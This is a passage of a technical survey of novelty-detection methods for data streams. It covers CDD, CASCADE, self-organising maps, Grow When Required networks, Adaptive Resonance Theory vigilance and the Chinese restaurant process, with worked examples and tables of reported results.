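Mendelson and Lerner compared CDD with seven other methods on four datasets. The intrusion dataset contains network connections from KDD Cup 1999, and the fraud dataset contains simulated mobile payments. In page-blocks, the novel items are pictures and lines among blocks of text, and in Satellite they are two kinds of vegetation among four kinds of soil. The table shows the AUROC of CDD, of *T*² with a single cluster, and of the best of the other six methods.

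| Dataset | CDD | *T*² with one cluster | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 89.8% | 87.9% | 83.0% |
| Intrusion | 98.7% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Page-blocks | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Satellite | 94.9% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

CDD has the highest average, 94.2%, but *T*² with one cluster averages 93.5%, so clustering and updating added little on these datasets. They helped far more on synthetic data with several well-separated clusters, where the single-cluster version did much worse once there were two clusters. CDD's AUROC also stayed high when one of two clusters moved, while five of the seven other methods got worse.

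CDD was worse at detecting one type of network attack, in which an outsider gains access to a machine. A plot showed that many of these attacks fell inside clusters of normal traffic, so neither a better threshold nor a longer wait would reveal them.

Mendelson and Lerner also tested CDD on 120 banana plants. They trained it on three days of normal watering, then gave three quarters of the plants 40% to 80% of their normal water for two weeks. CDD detected the under-watered plants with an AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 86.7% for *T*² with one cluster. On records of COVID-19 patients, it flagged eight of the 11 who died and wrongly flagged 15 of the 67 who recovered. The COVID-19 result is weak evidence because the sample was small and Mendelson and Lerner used part of the test data to decide which clusters to keep.

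CDD never groups the items it flags, so it would keep flagging members of class C one by one without identifying them as a class.

### Measuring detectors on streams

Faria, Goncalves and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation methodology for multiclass novelty detection algorithms*, noted that researchers had no agreed way to evaluate stream detectors with several classes. Gaudreault finds that the field still has no standard benchmark. Most test streams are ordinary datasets that researchers have put in some order. The results depend on which classes the researchers treat as known at the start, how much data they use for training, how long they wait between new classes, and whether they make members of a class arrive together or scattered.

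Many papers also use measures that don't suit the task. A common one counts the novel items that a detector classifies as known. Items still in the buffer don't count as errors, so a detector can score well without forming a new cluster. Measures that only distinguish known items from novel ones also ignore confusion between two new classes.

Gaudreault recommends two measures of accuracy:

- *M*₁ measures how well a detector separates known from novel items. It is the harmonic mean of the share of novel items not mistaken for known and the share of known items not mistaken for novel. If these are 90% and 50%, *M*₁ is 0.64. A detector that flags everything gets 0.
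- Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how well the detector's groups match the true classes. It is about 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, and it penalises splitting a class into many small groups.

In more than 1,300 experiments with four detectors, scores depended heavily on the set-up. When the share of classes known at the start rose from 20% to 60%, the average AMI of the detector ECHO increased by 0.205. When the share of known-class items used for training rose from 20% to 80%, ECSMiner's average *M*₁ on two-class data fell by 0.23. Differences this large could easily change which detector looks best.

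Gaudreault also introduces two measures of speed. Time to detection is the number of items of a new class that arrive before the detector first puts one in a novelty pattern. Time to classification is the average number of items of a class that the detector marks as unknown before it next classifies one.

Time to detection counts only members of the new class, so the actual delay also depends on how common the class is. A new kind of attack with a time to detection of 20 goes unnoticed for 20 items if its items arrive one after another, but for about 2,000 if they make up 1% of the stream.

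### CASCADE

Gaudreault's own detector, CASCADE, replaces the distance test for known classes with supervised classifiers, one trained to separate each known class from the rest. Each classifier has a minimum probability. If an item reaches the minimum for at least one classifier, another model assigns it to one of the known classes. Otherwise, the item goes into the buffer.

Once the buffer holds enough items, CASCADE describes each item by the classifiers' probabilities, its distances to the centroids of the known classes, and a compressed version of its original features. It then applies agglomerative clustering, which starts with single items and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Any group above a minimum size becomes a new class, and CASCADE trains a classifier for it.

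Unlike MINAS, CASCADE applies no additional test of tightness or distance, so ordinary items can form a false class if the classifiers wrongly reject many of them.

Gaudreault tested CASCADE on 11 datasets, with 55% of the classes known at the start. The table shows the averages. ECSMinerWF is a version of ECSMiner that doesn't need labels during the stream.

| Detector | Uses labels during the stream | *M*₁ | AMI |
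|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | Some | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| CASCADE | No | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| MINAS | No | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| ECSMiner | All | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| ECSMinerWF | No | 0.09 | 0.29 |

CASCADE had the best averages of the three detectors that don't use labels during the stream. It also needed less tuning than MINAS, as Gaudreault tried four combinations of settings for CASCADE and 72 for MINAS. But CASCADE's lead over MINAS was not statistically significant on either measure. Its results also varied widely, with an *M*₁ of 0.67 on one dataset and 0 on another.

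CASCADE's mean time to detection was 131 items, compared with 260 for MINAS, but the two averages cover different classes. MINAS found 16 new classes and CASCADE 13. Two of the classes that only MINAS found took it more than 1,600 items each, which raised its average. On the 12 classes that both found, MINAS was faster, needing about 58 items on average compared with about 138 for CASCADE.

CASCADE had the highest *M*₁ of the five detectors, 0.56, on NDSec1, a set of network attacks. But neither it nor the three other detectors in the speed comparison gave any of the four new attack types its own cluster. Gaudreault suggests that these classes may have been too small or overlapped too much with known ones.

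## How does a self-organising map detect novelty?

k-means moves only the centroid nearest to an item. A self-organising map (SOM), which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, also moves that centroid's neighbours. The map is a grid of units, usually two-dimensional. Each unit has a fixed place on the grid and a reference vector, which is a point in the space of the measurements that shifts during training. Units that are close on the grid come to represent similar inputs, so a SOM can lay out data with hundreds of features as a flat picture.

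### How the map learns

Bernard, Hueber and Girau (2019), in *Novelty detection with self-organizing maps for autonomous extraction of salient tracking features*, describe the standard training procedure:

1. Draw an input *x* from the training data.
2. Find the best-matching unit *c*, whose reference vector lies closest to *x*. This unit "wins" the input.
3. Move each unit *i* towards *x* by the rule

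*w*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *w*ᵢ(*t*) + α(*t*) *h*ᵢ(*t*) (*x* − *w*ᵢ(*t*))

Here *w*ᵢ is the reference vector of unit *i*, and α is the learning rate (unrelated to the concentration parameter of a Dirichlet process). The neighbourhood weight *h*ᵢ is 1 for the winner and falls with distance from it on the grid. A common choice is

*h*ᵢ(*t*) = exp( −*g*ᵢ² / (2σ(*t*)²) )

where *g*ᵢ is the grid distance between unit *i* and the winner, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Both α and σ shrink as training goes on. Bernard and colleagues suggest starting σ at around 20% of the longer side of the grid and ending at around 5% of the shorter side. The wide neighbourhood first puts the whole map in order, and the narrow one then lets individual units fit the data near them.

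Suppose a chain of five units starts with reference values of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, with α = 0.1 and σ = 1. The input is 9. Unit 5 wins and moves from 10 to 9.9. Unit 4 has a neighbourhood weight of 0.61 and moves from 7.5 to 7.59, and unit 3 has a weight of 0.14 and moves from 5 to 5.05. The other two hardly move.

If the neighbourhood contained only the winner, this would be k-means with one item processed at a time. *A Feature-Major Codebook for Memory-Efficient Sparse-Binary Self-Organizing Maps* (2026) explains the batch version, which first assigns every input to its best-matching unit, then replaces each reference vector with a weighted mean of the inputs won by that unit and its neighbours.

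### Scoring an input

Detection works like the nearest-centroid rule, with reference vectors in place of centroids. The novelty score is the quantisation error, which is the distance from the input to the reference vector of its best-matching unit. The grid affects where training places the reference vectors and lets people inspect the map visually, but it isn't used to compute the score.

Ypma and Duin (1997), in *Novelty Detection Using Self-Organizing Maps*, proposed an early SOM-based detector. According to Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *A Real–Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, it flags an input whose distance from every neighbourhood formed by the training data on the map exceeds a preset threshold. They add that it depends very strongly on the threshold and assumes that the data form clearly separated clusters. Other engineers used the technique to find machine faults,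 after training the map on recordings of normal operation.

Muñoz and Muruzábal (1995), in *Self-Organizing Maps for Outlier Detection*, took a single threshold from the box plot, a standard chart of how values are spread. If *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the errors that a quarter and three quarters of the items fall below, the threshold is

*Q*₃ + 1.5 (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

With one unit at each centroid of the small example, the threshold would be about 2.4 and would flag about 1.6% of ordinary items.

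Muñoz and Muruzábal tested the rule on 909 handwritten-style capital letters, each described by 15 numbers. Nine of the letters were deliberately distorted. The rule caught eight of them and also flagged 16 of the 900 normal letters. With a map of 20 by 20 units, it caught seven distorted letters and flagged 14 normal ones. The distorted letters were part of the training data, so this was outlier detection as Yang and colleagues define it.

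Outliers in the training data can also attract units of their own. In another test, Muñoz and Muruzábal generated 2,000 items with 20 features, of which 200 were outliers in one tight cluster. Four units moved to that cluster, and the outliers had unusually low errors. An upper threshold alone would have missed all 200 and flagged 13 ordinary items.

Muñoz and Muruzábal look for such clusters by computing, for each unit, the median distance between its reference vector and those of its neighbours on the grid. In a smaller example with 20 clustered outliers, most of these medians were between 0.7 and 1.3, but some in one corner of the map were about five times the average. All 20 outliers belonged to the unit in that corner. Someone has to look at the map and decide which units are suspect.

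Engineers still use quantisation errors to detect novelty. *Federated Learning for Efficient Condition Monitoring and Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a system for industrial sensors that uses a 50 by 50 map and sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean training error. As with k-means, errors on training items are smaller than those on new ordinary items, and the gap is wide if a map of this size has only a few training items per unit.

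Bernard and colleagues apply the idea to video. They cut a background image into small square patches and train a 10 by 10 map on them. When a new frame arrives, they replace each patch with the reference vector of its best-matching unit and compare the result with the original. The map reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, so they show up as large differences between the two images.

In the example clips, ducks on a lake and a dog in the snow stood out. Ripples on the water produced almost no error, but the edges of trees produced a lot, and in some cases the software tracked badly reconstructed background instead of the new object. Bernard and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They selected a few clips and did not measure error rates.

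### What runs in parallel

Each unit can compute its distance to the input independently of the others, so with one processor per unit, the time for this step doesn't depend on the size of the map. The updates in step 3 can also run in parallel once the winning unit's identity has been sent to every unit.

Choosing the winner, however, requires comparing all the units. Bernard and colleagues point out that this needs a central mechanism, so Kohonen's map isn't fully distributed. The comparison can still be fast. If processors compare units in pairs, then compare the winners in pairs until one remains, 100 units need seven rounds and 6,300 need 13.

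Detection with a single threshold only requires checking whether any unit lies within that distance of the input, though this still means combining a signal from every unit. Computing the distances in parallel isn't specific to SOMs, since the distances to k-means centroids are just as independent of each other.

A serial computer has to compute the distances one after another, so the work grows with the number of units. With 16 features, a 10 by 10 map requires 1,600 squared differences for each input, and a 50 by 50 map requires 40,000.

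In *torchsom*, Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2025) timed training with their own software library and with MiniSom, a widely used library that updates the map after every item. The table shows the times for 16,000 synthetic items with 300 features. The CPU (an ordinary processor) had 16 cores, and the GPU (a graphics processor) had 5,120 simpler ones.

| Units | MiniSom on the CPU | torchsom on the CPU | torchsom on the GPU |
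|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 900 s | 22.7 s | 13.1 s |
| 6,300 | 25,860 s | 130 s | 15.6 s |

When the map had about 17 times as many units, MiniSom took 29 times as long, while torchsom on the GPU took only 1.2 times as long. Most of the gap between the two libraries comes from software, because torchsom processes items in batches. Comparing torchsom on the CPU and the GPU is a fairer test of parallel hardware. The GPU was 1.7 times faster with the small map and about eight times faster with the large one. A GPU has a limited number of cores, so the time must eventually grow with the map.

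### Units that settle between clusters

Because neighbours share updates, a unit can settle where there are no data. Suppose the neighbourhood in the chain of five has shrunk until only the winner and the units next to it move noticeably. Units 1 and 2 settle in cluster A, near −0.8 and 0.8, and units 4 and 5 in cluster B, near 9.2 and 10.8.

Unit 3 wins almost nothing, but it moves a little whenever unit 2 or unit 4 wins. Unit 2 wins about 30 of the 100 items, with an average of 0.8, and unit 4 wins about 20, with an average of 9.2. The two pulls balance at

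(30 × 0.8 + 20 × 9.2) / 50 ≈ 4.2

The novel item at 5 now has a quantisation error of only 0.8. About 10% of ordinary items have larger errors, so any threshold low enough to flag the novel item would give a false-alarm rate of at least 10%. A threshold of 2.2, which flags about 0.27% of ordinary items, would accept everything from 2.0 to 6.4.

k-means is much less prone to this fault, because nothing drags an idle centroid into the gap.

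The simplest remedy is to drop units that won few or no training items. Without unit 3, the item at 5 is 4.2 from the nearest unit, so it is easy to flag. Muñoz and Muruzábal removed empty units from some of their plots, and in a test with five clusters, such units formed clear borders between the clusters. The dead-unit fraction, the share of units that win nothing, is also a standard measure of a map's quality. But if the minimum number of wins is too high, the detector loses units that represent rare ordinary items and then flags those items as novel.

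Another remedy is to give each unit its own threshold, based on its distances from the training items assigned to it. As with k-means clusters, this also helps when some groups are more spread out than others. A SOM puts most of its units where the data are dense, as Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*. Errors are therefore smaller there than in sparse regions.

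Local thresholds don't reliably solve the problem of unit 3. If the unit won no training items, its threshold can be zero, so it will accept nothing. But if it won a single stray member of A at 2.5, its threshold could be 1.7, which is enough to accept the item at 5. Combining local thresholds with a minimum number of wins is safer.

*Anomaly Detection Using Self-Organizing Maps-Based K-Nearest Neighbor Algorithm*, a paper on faults in cooling-fan bearings, proposes a different score. The method removes units dominated by noise, finds the few remaining units nearest to the input, and measures the input's distance from their centroid. This makes the score less sensitive to any one badly placed unit.

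The paper claims that the method puts no limits on how the units are distributed, but the small example contradicts this. After unit 3 is removed, the two units nearest to the item at 5 are at 0.8 and 9.2. Their centroid is exactly 5, so the novel item gets a score of zero.

### A robot that learns to ignore what is familiar

Marsland and colleagues at the University of Manchester used a SOM to detect novelty on a mobile robot. They wanted the robot to learn a "clean" environment, then inspect others and report anything new. Their filter measures novelty by how often the winning unit has already responded, as well as by how well the map matches the input.

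The robot, a Nomad 200, followed a wall and took readings from 16 sonar sensors. Every 10 cm, it passed the readings to a 10 by 10 map as a vector of 16 numbers between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for closer objects. The winner and its eight neighbours each moved a quarter of the way towards the input. This learning rate stayed constant so that the map could keep learning.

Each unit was connected to a single output by a synapse, a connection whose strength changes with use. The model copies habituation, the process by which an animal stops responding to something it meets repeatedly. The strength *y* of a synapse follows the equation

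τ d*y*/d*t* = α (*y*₀ − *y*) − *S*

Here *y*₀ is the original strength, *S* is the stimulus, and α is now a constant that controls recovery. The strength changes faster when the constant τ is smaller. For the winner and its neighbours, *S* is the squared distance between the input and the reference vector. For all other units, *S* is zero, so their synapses recover.

Marsland and colleagues used three values of τ: 3.33 for the winner, 14.33 for its neighbours and 100 for the rest. They illustrated the equation with *y*₀ = 1, α = 1.05 and a constant stimulus of 1. With these values, the winner's synapse falls to about 0.24 after five presentations and eventually levels off near 0.05. Once the stimulus stops, the synapse takes about 280 presentations to recover, during which the robot travels 28 metres.

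In the first experiment, the robot travelled 10 metres along corridor A several times. Marsland and colleagues alternated learning runs with test runs in which the filter did not change. At first everything produced a strong response. The response to plain wall soon faded, then the response to the doors and a crack in the wall, and by the sixth run the robot hardly responded to anything.

They then moved it to corridor B, which looked similar. It responded only to the doorways, which were set deeper into the wall than those in A. As a control, they trained the filter in an open area instead and tested it in B, where it flagged much more as novel. Its responses in B therefore depended on its earlier training. It did not detect the notice boards in B because they were above the sonar sensors.

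The second experiment tested whether the robot would forget features it had not met for a while and find them novel again. Marsland and colleagues took a robot that knew corridor A, opened a door and let the robot learn the changed corridor. After each learning run, they closed the door and tested the robot again. Over three runs, the open door became familiar and the closed door became steadily more novel. Similarly, when the robot learned corridor B and returned to A for the tests, the features of A that B lacked, including the crack, became novel again.

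Forgetting keeps rare events novel, which is useful if a person occasionally walks past the robot. But the robot will also keep reporting harmless things that appear less than about once every 280 readings.

The experiments show that the mechanism works in principle, but not how accurate it is. Marsland and colleagues graph the responses from a few runs in two similar corridors, and report no false-alarm rate or comparison with a plain distance threshold.

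Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro's *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (2000) compared clustering methods on a smaller robot that turned towards unfamiliar flashing lights. Each version of the filter had 12 units. k-means recognised two of the more complicated flash patterns more accurately than the SOM, which was slower to respond and sometimes made mistakes. The test was small and qualitative, but it gives no reason to prefer a SOM to k-means.

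Habituation doesn't fully solve the problem of a unit between clusters, either. In the chain of five, unit 3 almost never wins, but its synapse still weakens because habituation also affects the winner's neighbours, and unit 3 is next to the winner about half the time. With the constants above and a stimulus of 1, its synapse would average about 0.17, compared with 0.08 for unit 2 and 1 for an unused synapse, so the item at 5 would not produce a large response.

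### When the map is full

Marsland and colleagues identify a more general fault. The designer has to fix the size of the map in advance, so the map can fill up, and the robot then classifies new things as familiar. Some unit always wins, however poor the match, so once most units have responded to earlier inputs, a new input will probably activate a synapse that is already weak.

Forgetting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the 100 units, again with a stimulus of 1. Ignoring the edges of the grid, each unit wins 1% of the time and is next to the winner 8% of the time. The synapses then average about 0.54, so a completely new input gets roughly half the response it would get from an unused map. Without forgetting, all the synapses would eventually fall to about 0.05.

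Continued learning also overwrites what the map learned earlier. At a learning rate of 0.25, five presentations of a new input move the winning unit 76% of the way towards it, and away from whatever the unit represented before. A larger map delays both problems, but the designer would need to know how varied the robot's surroundings will be. Marsland and colleagues suggest combining several networks of different sizes, or using a network that adds units as it learns.

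## How do self-organising networks add units for inputs they do not match?

Marsland, Shapiro and Nehmzow (2002) dealt with the problem of the full map by not fixing the number of units. *A self-organising network that grows when required* describes a network that starts with two units and adds another whenever an input matches none of the existing ones well enough. The network links units that respond to similar inputs instead of arranging them on a grid, and a unit's neighbours are the units linked to it.

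### The Grow When Required network

The Grow When Required (GWR) network handles each input *x* in seven steps, which Pitonakova and Bullock (2020), in *The robustness-fidelity trade-off in Grow When Required neural networks*, also follow with small changes:

1. Find the best-matching unit *s* and the second-best unit *t*. Link them, or reset the age of their link to zero if they already have one.
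2. Compute the activity of *s*, which is *a* = exp(−*d*), where *d* is the quantisation error. Activity is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. Look up the firing counter of *s*, a number *h* that starts at 1 and falls each time the unit wins.
4. If *a* and *h* are both below their thresholds, add a unit halfway between *x* and *s*. Link it to *s* and *t*, and delete the link between those two.
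5. If not, move *s* towards *x*, and its neighbours by a smaller amount. The moves shrink as the counters fall.
6. Lower the counter of *s* and, usually more slowly, those of its neighbours.
7. Add one to the age of every link that *s* has. Delete links that are too old, and any unit that has no links left.

Suppose the small example has trained units at 0 and 10, and the input is 5. Both units have an activity of exp(−5), or about 0.007, so they tie. The network adds the new unit at 2.5 if the unit at 0 wins the tie, or at 7.5 if the unit at 10 wins.

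The firing counter shows whether a poorly matching unit has had little training and should move, or already represents something else, in which case the network needs another unit. The counter follows the habituation equation from the group's earlier robot. With Pitonakova and Bullock's constants, it falls from 1 to 0.70, 0.49, 0.35 and 0.26 over a unit's first four wins. The fourth win takes it below their threshold of 0.3, so the unit then counts as trained.

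If the next four inputs also measure 5, the new unit moves from 2.5 to about 3.9. Its activity for a fifth such input is 0.35, so the network adds another unit, at about 4.5, if the activity threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.2.

Pitonakova and Bullock use the winning unit's counter as the novelty score and report a novelty when it is at least 0.9. The first input at 5 gets a low score because the unit that wins it is well trained. The method can raise an alarm only when another input arrives near 5 and the new unit wins it.

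That alarm may never come if ordinary items arrive in between. The new unit is a neighbour of both old ones, so its counter falls whenever either of them wins. With the constant that Marsland and colleagues used for neighbours on their earlier robot, two ordinary inputs lower the counter to 0.87. This matters less on a robot, which usually senses a new object several times in a row. For items that arrive independently, treating the addition of a unit as the alarm would be safer.

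Ageing links is meant to remove units that no longer represent anything, but it wouldn't remove a unit that a single misreading had left at 2.5. That unit is the second-best match for nearly every item in A and B, so its links keep returning to age zero. Pitonakova and Bullock found that deleting old links often made their networks perform worse, so they switched it off. They suggest that the network shouldn't learn rare outliers in the first place.

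### Growth on a schedule

The links and their ageing come from an earlier method, Growing Neural Gas, which Bernd Fritzke published in 1995. It adds units at fixed intervals, for example after every 100 inputs. Each input's squared distance from the winning unit is added to that unit's error total. At the end of each interval, the network finds the unit with the largest total and adds a new unit halfway between it and its neighbour with the largest total.

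With units at 0 and 10, the network adds the first new unit at 5, whether or not any input has measured 5. Even if one has, the network waits until the interval ends before adding the unit. A new unit therefore does not indicate novelty, and here it would make an input at 5 look familiar.

Marsland, Shapiro and Nehmzow wanted a network that grows quickly when the inputs change and stops growing once it matches them. Growing Neural Gas, which adds units on a schedule, is better suited to other purposes. For example, *AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (2025) uses it to follow clusters in drifting, unlabelled data streams, because nobody needs to choose the number of units beforehand.

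A map can also grow because of where the winning unit is. *SatSOM* (2025), which adapts the self-organising map to learning a series of tasks, proposes enlarging the grid whenever the winner is too close to the grid's edge. This gives the map more room, but an unfamiliar input would not trigger growth if its best match were in the middle of a large grid.

### Vigilance in Adaptive Resonance Theory

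Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART) is older than both growing networks. Stephen Grossberg developed it as a theory of how brains learn new things without losing old ones, and it gave rise to a family of clustering algorithms. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) explains that these algorithms process each input in two stages. An activation function first ranks the existing clusters. The algorithm then checks them in that order by computing a second number, the match. If a cluster's match reaches a threshold called the vigilance parameter, the algorithm assigns the input to that cluster and adjusts the cluster to include it. Otherwise, it tries the next cluster, and if none reaches the threshold, it creates a new one for the input.

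In Fuzzy ART, a common version, each cluster is a box around its members. With one feature scaled from 0 to 1, the match is 1 minus the width the box would have if it stretched to include the input. Suppose the scale covers measurements from −5 to 15, and A's box runs from −2.5 to 2.5. To include the item at 5, the box would have to be 7.5 wide, or 0.375 of the scale, so the match is 0.625. B's box, from 7.5 to 12.5, gives the same match.

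With a vigilance of 0.7, both boxes fail and the item starts a new cluster. With 0.6, it joins A or B. With 0.8, no box can be wider than 4, so A splits into at least two clusters. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, but the vigilance largely determines it.

Qu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory*, say that this sensitivity to vigilance severely limits Fuzzy ART for non-experts. Their version clusters the data repeatedly, identifies clusters whose size keeps changing, and adapts the similarity thresholds. They report that it is less affected by a badly chosen vigilance. It still needs a starting value, and repeated passes don't help when items arrive once and aren't stored.

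### A growing Gaussian mixture

Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, applied the idea of growth to a Gaussian mixture to reduce the number of thresholds that someone has to choose by hand. As their model works through a training set of normal items, it uses a threshold to check whether the existing bell curves cover each item, and adds a new one if they don't. It then applies the same threshold to later items, so an item is novel if it would have required a new bell curve during training.

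In the small example, suppose the rule adds a component for any item more than 3 standard deviations from every existing component. Once training has produced components for A and B, the item at 5 is 5 standard deviations from both, so it is novel under the same threshold used to add components.

Using one threshold both to add components and to raise alarms means that the two can't be adjusted separately. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the components fewer and broader. As with k-means, a misreading in the training data can get its own component.

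Roberts and Tarassenko demonstrated the method on a sample problem in medical signal processing and used it to detect epileptic seizures within a recording.

### Tests on robots

Marsland, Shapiro and Nehmzow compared the GWR network with Growing Neural Gas on a robot inspection task. They also used two benchmark datasets to compare it with a support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ordinary data. Later experiments replaced the robot's sonar with a camera.

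Nehmzow and Vieira Neto, in *Novelty-Based Visual Inspection Using Mobile Robots*, drove a robot five times around an empty arena while a GWR network learned from its images. They then stopped the learning, put an orange football in one corner and sent the robot round again. When they described each image by a single histogram of its colours, the ball was not clearly visible in the novelty scores. When they used ten histograms from small patches around the most conspicuous points, it stood out. The rule for adding units was the same both times, so the better result came from the change in how the images were described. The corners of the arena continued to produce peaks in the novelty scores during learning, because the view changed so much as the robot turned.

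In both phases of that experiment, learning and detection were separate. Pitonakova and Bullock also tested running them together. Their simulated robot moved through a room or a corridor and sensed coloured lights, each described by its colour, distance and angle. After the network had learned the surroundings over 20 passes, four new objects (boxes in the room, open doors in the corridor) appeared one after another, and the network had to report each one and then learn it. In a second task, four familiar objects disappeared instead. They repeated every experiment 100 times, far more than is usual with real robots.

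They compared four versions of the network. The "specialist" takes in only the nearest few lights and has a high activity threshold, so it grows many units. The "generalist" takes in more lights and has a low threshold. In the two "plastic" versions, the number of inputs to each unit adjusts to the number of lights in view. The table gives each network's median size and learning time in the corridor, and the approximate share of disappearances it reported at the first encounter.

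| Network | Activity threshold | Units | Passes to learn | Disappearances reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.8 | 304.5 | 13 | Highest of the four |
| Generalist | 0.2 | 70.5 | 11 | Usually 40–60% |
| Plastic, balanced growth | 0.2 | 77 | 6.5 | Usually 40–60% |
| Plastic, rapid growth | 0.2 | 46 | 3 | 15–25% |

The smallest network learned fastest and handled sensor noise best, but it was the worst at detecting missing objects. When a box disappeared, the network matched the bare wall behind it with a similar wall elsewhere. The specialist network could distinguish such scenes, but noise made it grow to about ten times the size of the others and report novelty whether or not anything was new.

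Performance also fell when objects appeared in succession. In the room, the networks' detection rate for the first box was usually about 90%. With five passes between boxes, the specialist reported the fourth only about 30% of the time, and the generalist about 45%. The boxes looked alike, so a network that had learned one tended to recognise the next. This is an error only if a familiar box in a new place counts as novel. When Pitonakova and Bullock added the robot's coordinates to the input, all four networks reported every new box in the room. However, these coordinates were exact, and a real robot has to estimate its position.

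In the task with new objects, fewer than 10% of each network's reports were false, though new objects were common, with one appearing every pass or every five passes.

### Growing networks in continual learning

Recent work uses growing networks mostly for continual learning, which means learning new classes or conditions without forgetting earlier ones. In *Reconfigurable Selector‐Only Memory (SOM) for Scalable Neuromorphic Computing*, Wen, Yi and colleagues (2026) simulated a GWR network with parameters measured on a new type of memory cell (the "SOM" of the title, not a self-organising map). They introduced the ten MNIST digits one at a time, with 6,000 training images in each stage. The growing network ended with 2.67 times the accuracy of a fixed 250-unit network, with 70% as many units. The fixed network was a weak baseline because it started from random values, and the test measured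 classification of known digits, not detection of new ones.

Aghelias, Girau and Frezza-Buet (2026), in *General Continual Unsupervised Learning with Augmented Vector Quantization*, describe GWR-type networks as good at following drift but fragile under noise. Their method detects changes in the data with a separate Gaussian mixture rather than from network growth. It scores each input with the mixture and averages the scores over a window of recent inputs. Only a high average counts as a change of conditions, so isolated noise has little effect.

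They tested this on artificial points from three slowly moving discs, with background noise and a switch between discs every 10,000 inputs. Their score divides the quantisation error of k-means by that of the network, so 1 means the network fits the data as well as k-means. The score stayed around 0.8, except for brief drops after switches. A GWR network scored about 0.9 on data that never changed. The score measures how well the units fit the current data, but not how often the detector misses a switch or reports a false one.

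A related design in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025) runs on a chip that imitates neurons. Each unit stores one example, called a prototype. The better the input matches the prototype, the sooner the unit signals, and the first unit to signal is the winner. If no unit signals within a set time, a separate novelty neuron fires and an unused unit stores the input. Because the chip uses timing to find both the winner and the mismatch, it avoids the rounds of pairwise comparison that a conventional parallel processor needs. Predicting and learning take 0.33 milliseconds per input, excluding the time to extract features from the image.

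Hajizada and colleagues tested the system on videos of 40 object classes. After 25 videos of each class, its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points below that of a method that replays stored examples, and 6.2 points below that of one that also learns the covariance of the features. It was 3.0 points less accurate than the original software version of the algorithm, mainly because the chip used a lower similarity threshold to store fewer prototypes. The system needs the correct label after each prediction, and stores a new prototype whenever the prediction is wrong.

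### What the threshold means

The activity threshold *a* in a GWR network is equivalent to a distance threshold, because exp(−*d*) is below *a* exactly when *d* is above −ln *a*. The table shows the effect of several thresholds in the small example, with one trained unit at each centroid.

| Activity threshold | Distance at which the network adds a unit | Ordinary items beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 92% |
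| 0.7 | 0.36 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.27% |

The network would add a unit for the item at 5 with any of the four thresholds. With the higher ones, it would also add many units inside A and B before it stopped growing.

A threshold that works for one kind of data can be useless for another. If we divided every measurement by 100, the item at 5 would have an activity of 0.95, and the network would not add a unit at any of the four thresholds. Nehmzow and Vieira Neto used a threshold of 0.9 for their colour histograms. The values in each histogram add up to 1, so two histograms are at most √2 apart, and the activity of a unit that represents one is at least 0.24. Nehmzow and Vieira Neto's network would never have added a unit for the football with the threshold of 0.2 that worked in Pitonakova and Bullock's corridor. Pitonakova and Bullock had to change the specialist's threshold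 from 0.7 to 0.8 even between their own room and corridor to get the best results.

The novelty score reflects how often a unit has won, not the probability that the input is novel. A counter of 0.70, for example, means that the unit has won once before. Over 100 runs, Pitonakova and Bullock found that the balanced-growth network reported a new box about 95% of the time at the first encounter and 45% at the second, but they point out that these rates don't give a confidence level for any single report. As one remedy, they discuss counting how many times the network reports novelty within a fixed period and basing the confidence on that count.

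Roberts and Tarassenko's mixture assigns probabilities only to the clusters it already has. In the small example, the weights of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1 and leave no probability for a cluster that hasn't appeared yet.

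## How does a Dirichlet process decide that an item belongs to a new cluster?

A Dirichlet process mixture always gives the next item some probability of starting a new cluster. In the small example, with a common choice of settings, this probability is 1 in 101 before the item is measured. The measurement then raises or lowers it.

Statisticians call such a model non-parametric because it has no fixed number of clusters, and therefore no fixed number of parameters. Rao (2015), in *Dirichlet process mixtures and nonparametric Bayesian approaches to clustering*, contrasts this with a model in which the true number of clusters is unknown but finite, and stays the same however many items arrive. The non-parametric model has infinitely many clusters. Any dataset contains items from only some of them, so more data can always reveal another.

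### The Chinese restaurant process

The model's prior, which applies before anyone looks at the measurement, is usually called the Chinese restaurant process. *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Biomedical Data Analysis* (2017) traces the analogy to Aldous in 1985. Items are customers who enter a restaurant one at a time, and clusters are its tables, of which there are infinitely many. Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty table with a probability proportional to α, the concentration parameter.

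After *n* items, the next one therefore has these probabilities:

- *N*/(*n* + α) of joining a known cluster with *N* members
- α/(*n* + α) of starting a new cluster

With α = 1 and the 100 items of the small example, the probabilities are 59.4% for cluster A, 39.6% for cluster B and 1.0% for a new cluster.

Although customers arrive in sequence, the process is exchangeable, so the order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of a grouping. The probability that the first two customers share a table and the third sits alone is 1/(1 + α) × α/(2 + α). The probability that the first and third share a table and the second sits alone is α/(1 + α) × 1/(2 + α), which is the same. An item from last year therefore counts as much towards the size of a cluster as one from a minute ago.

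### Where the rule comes from

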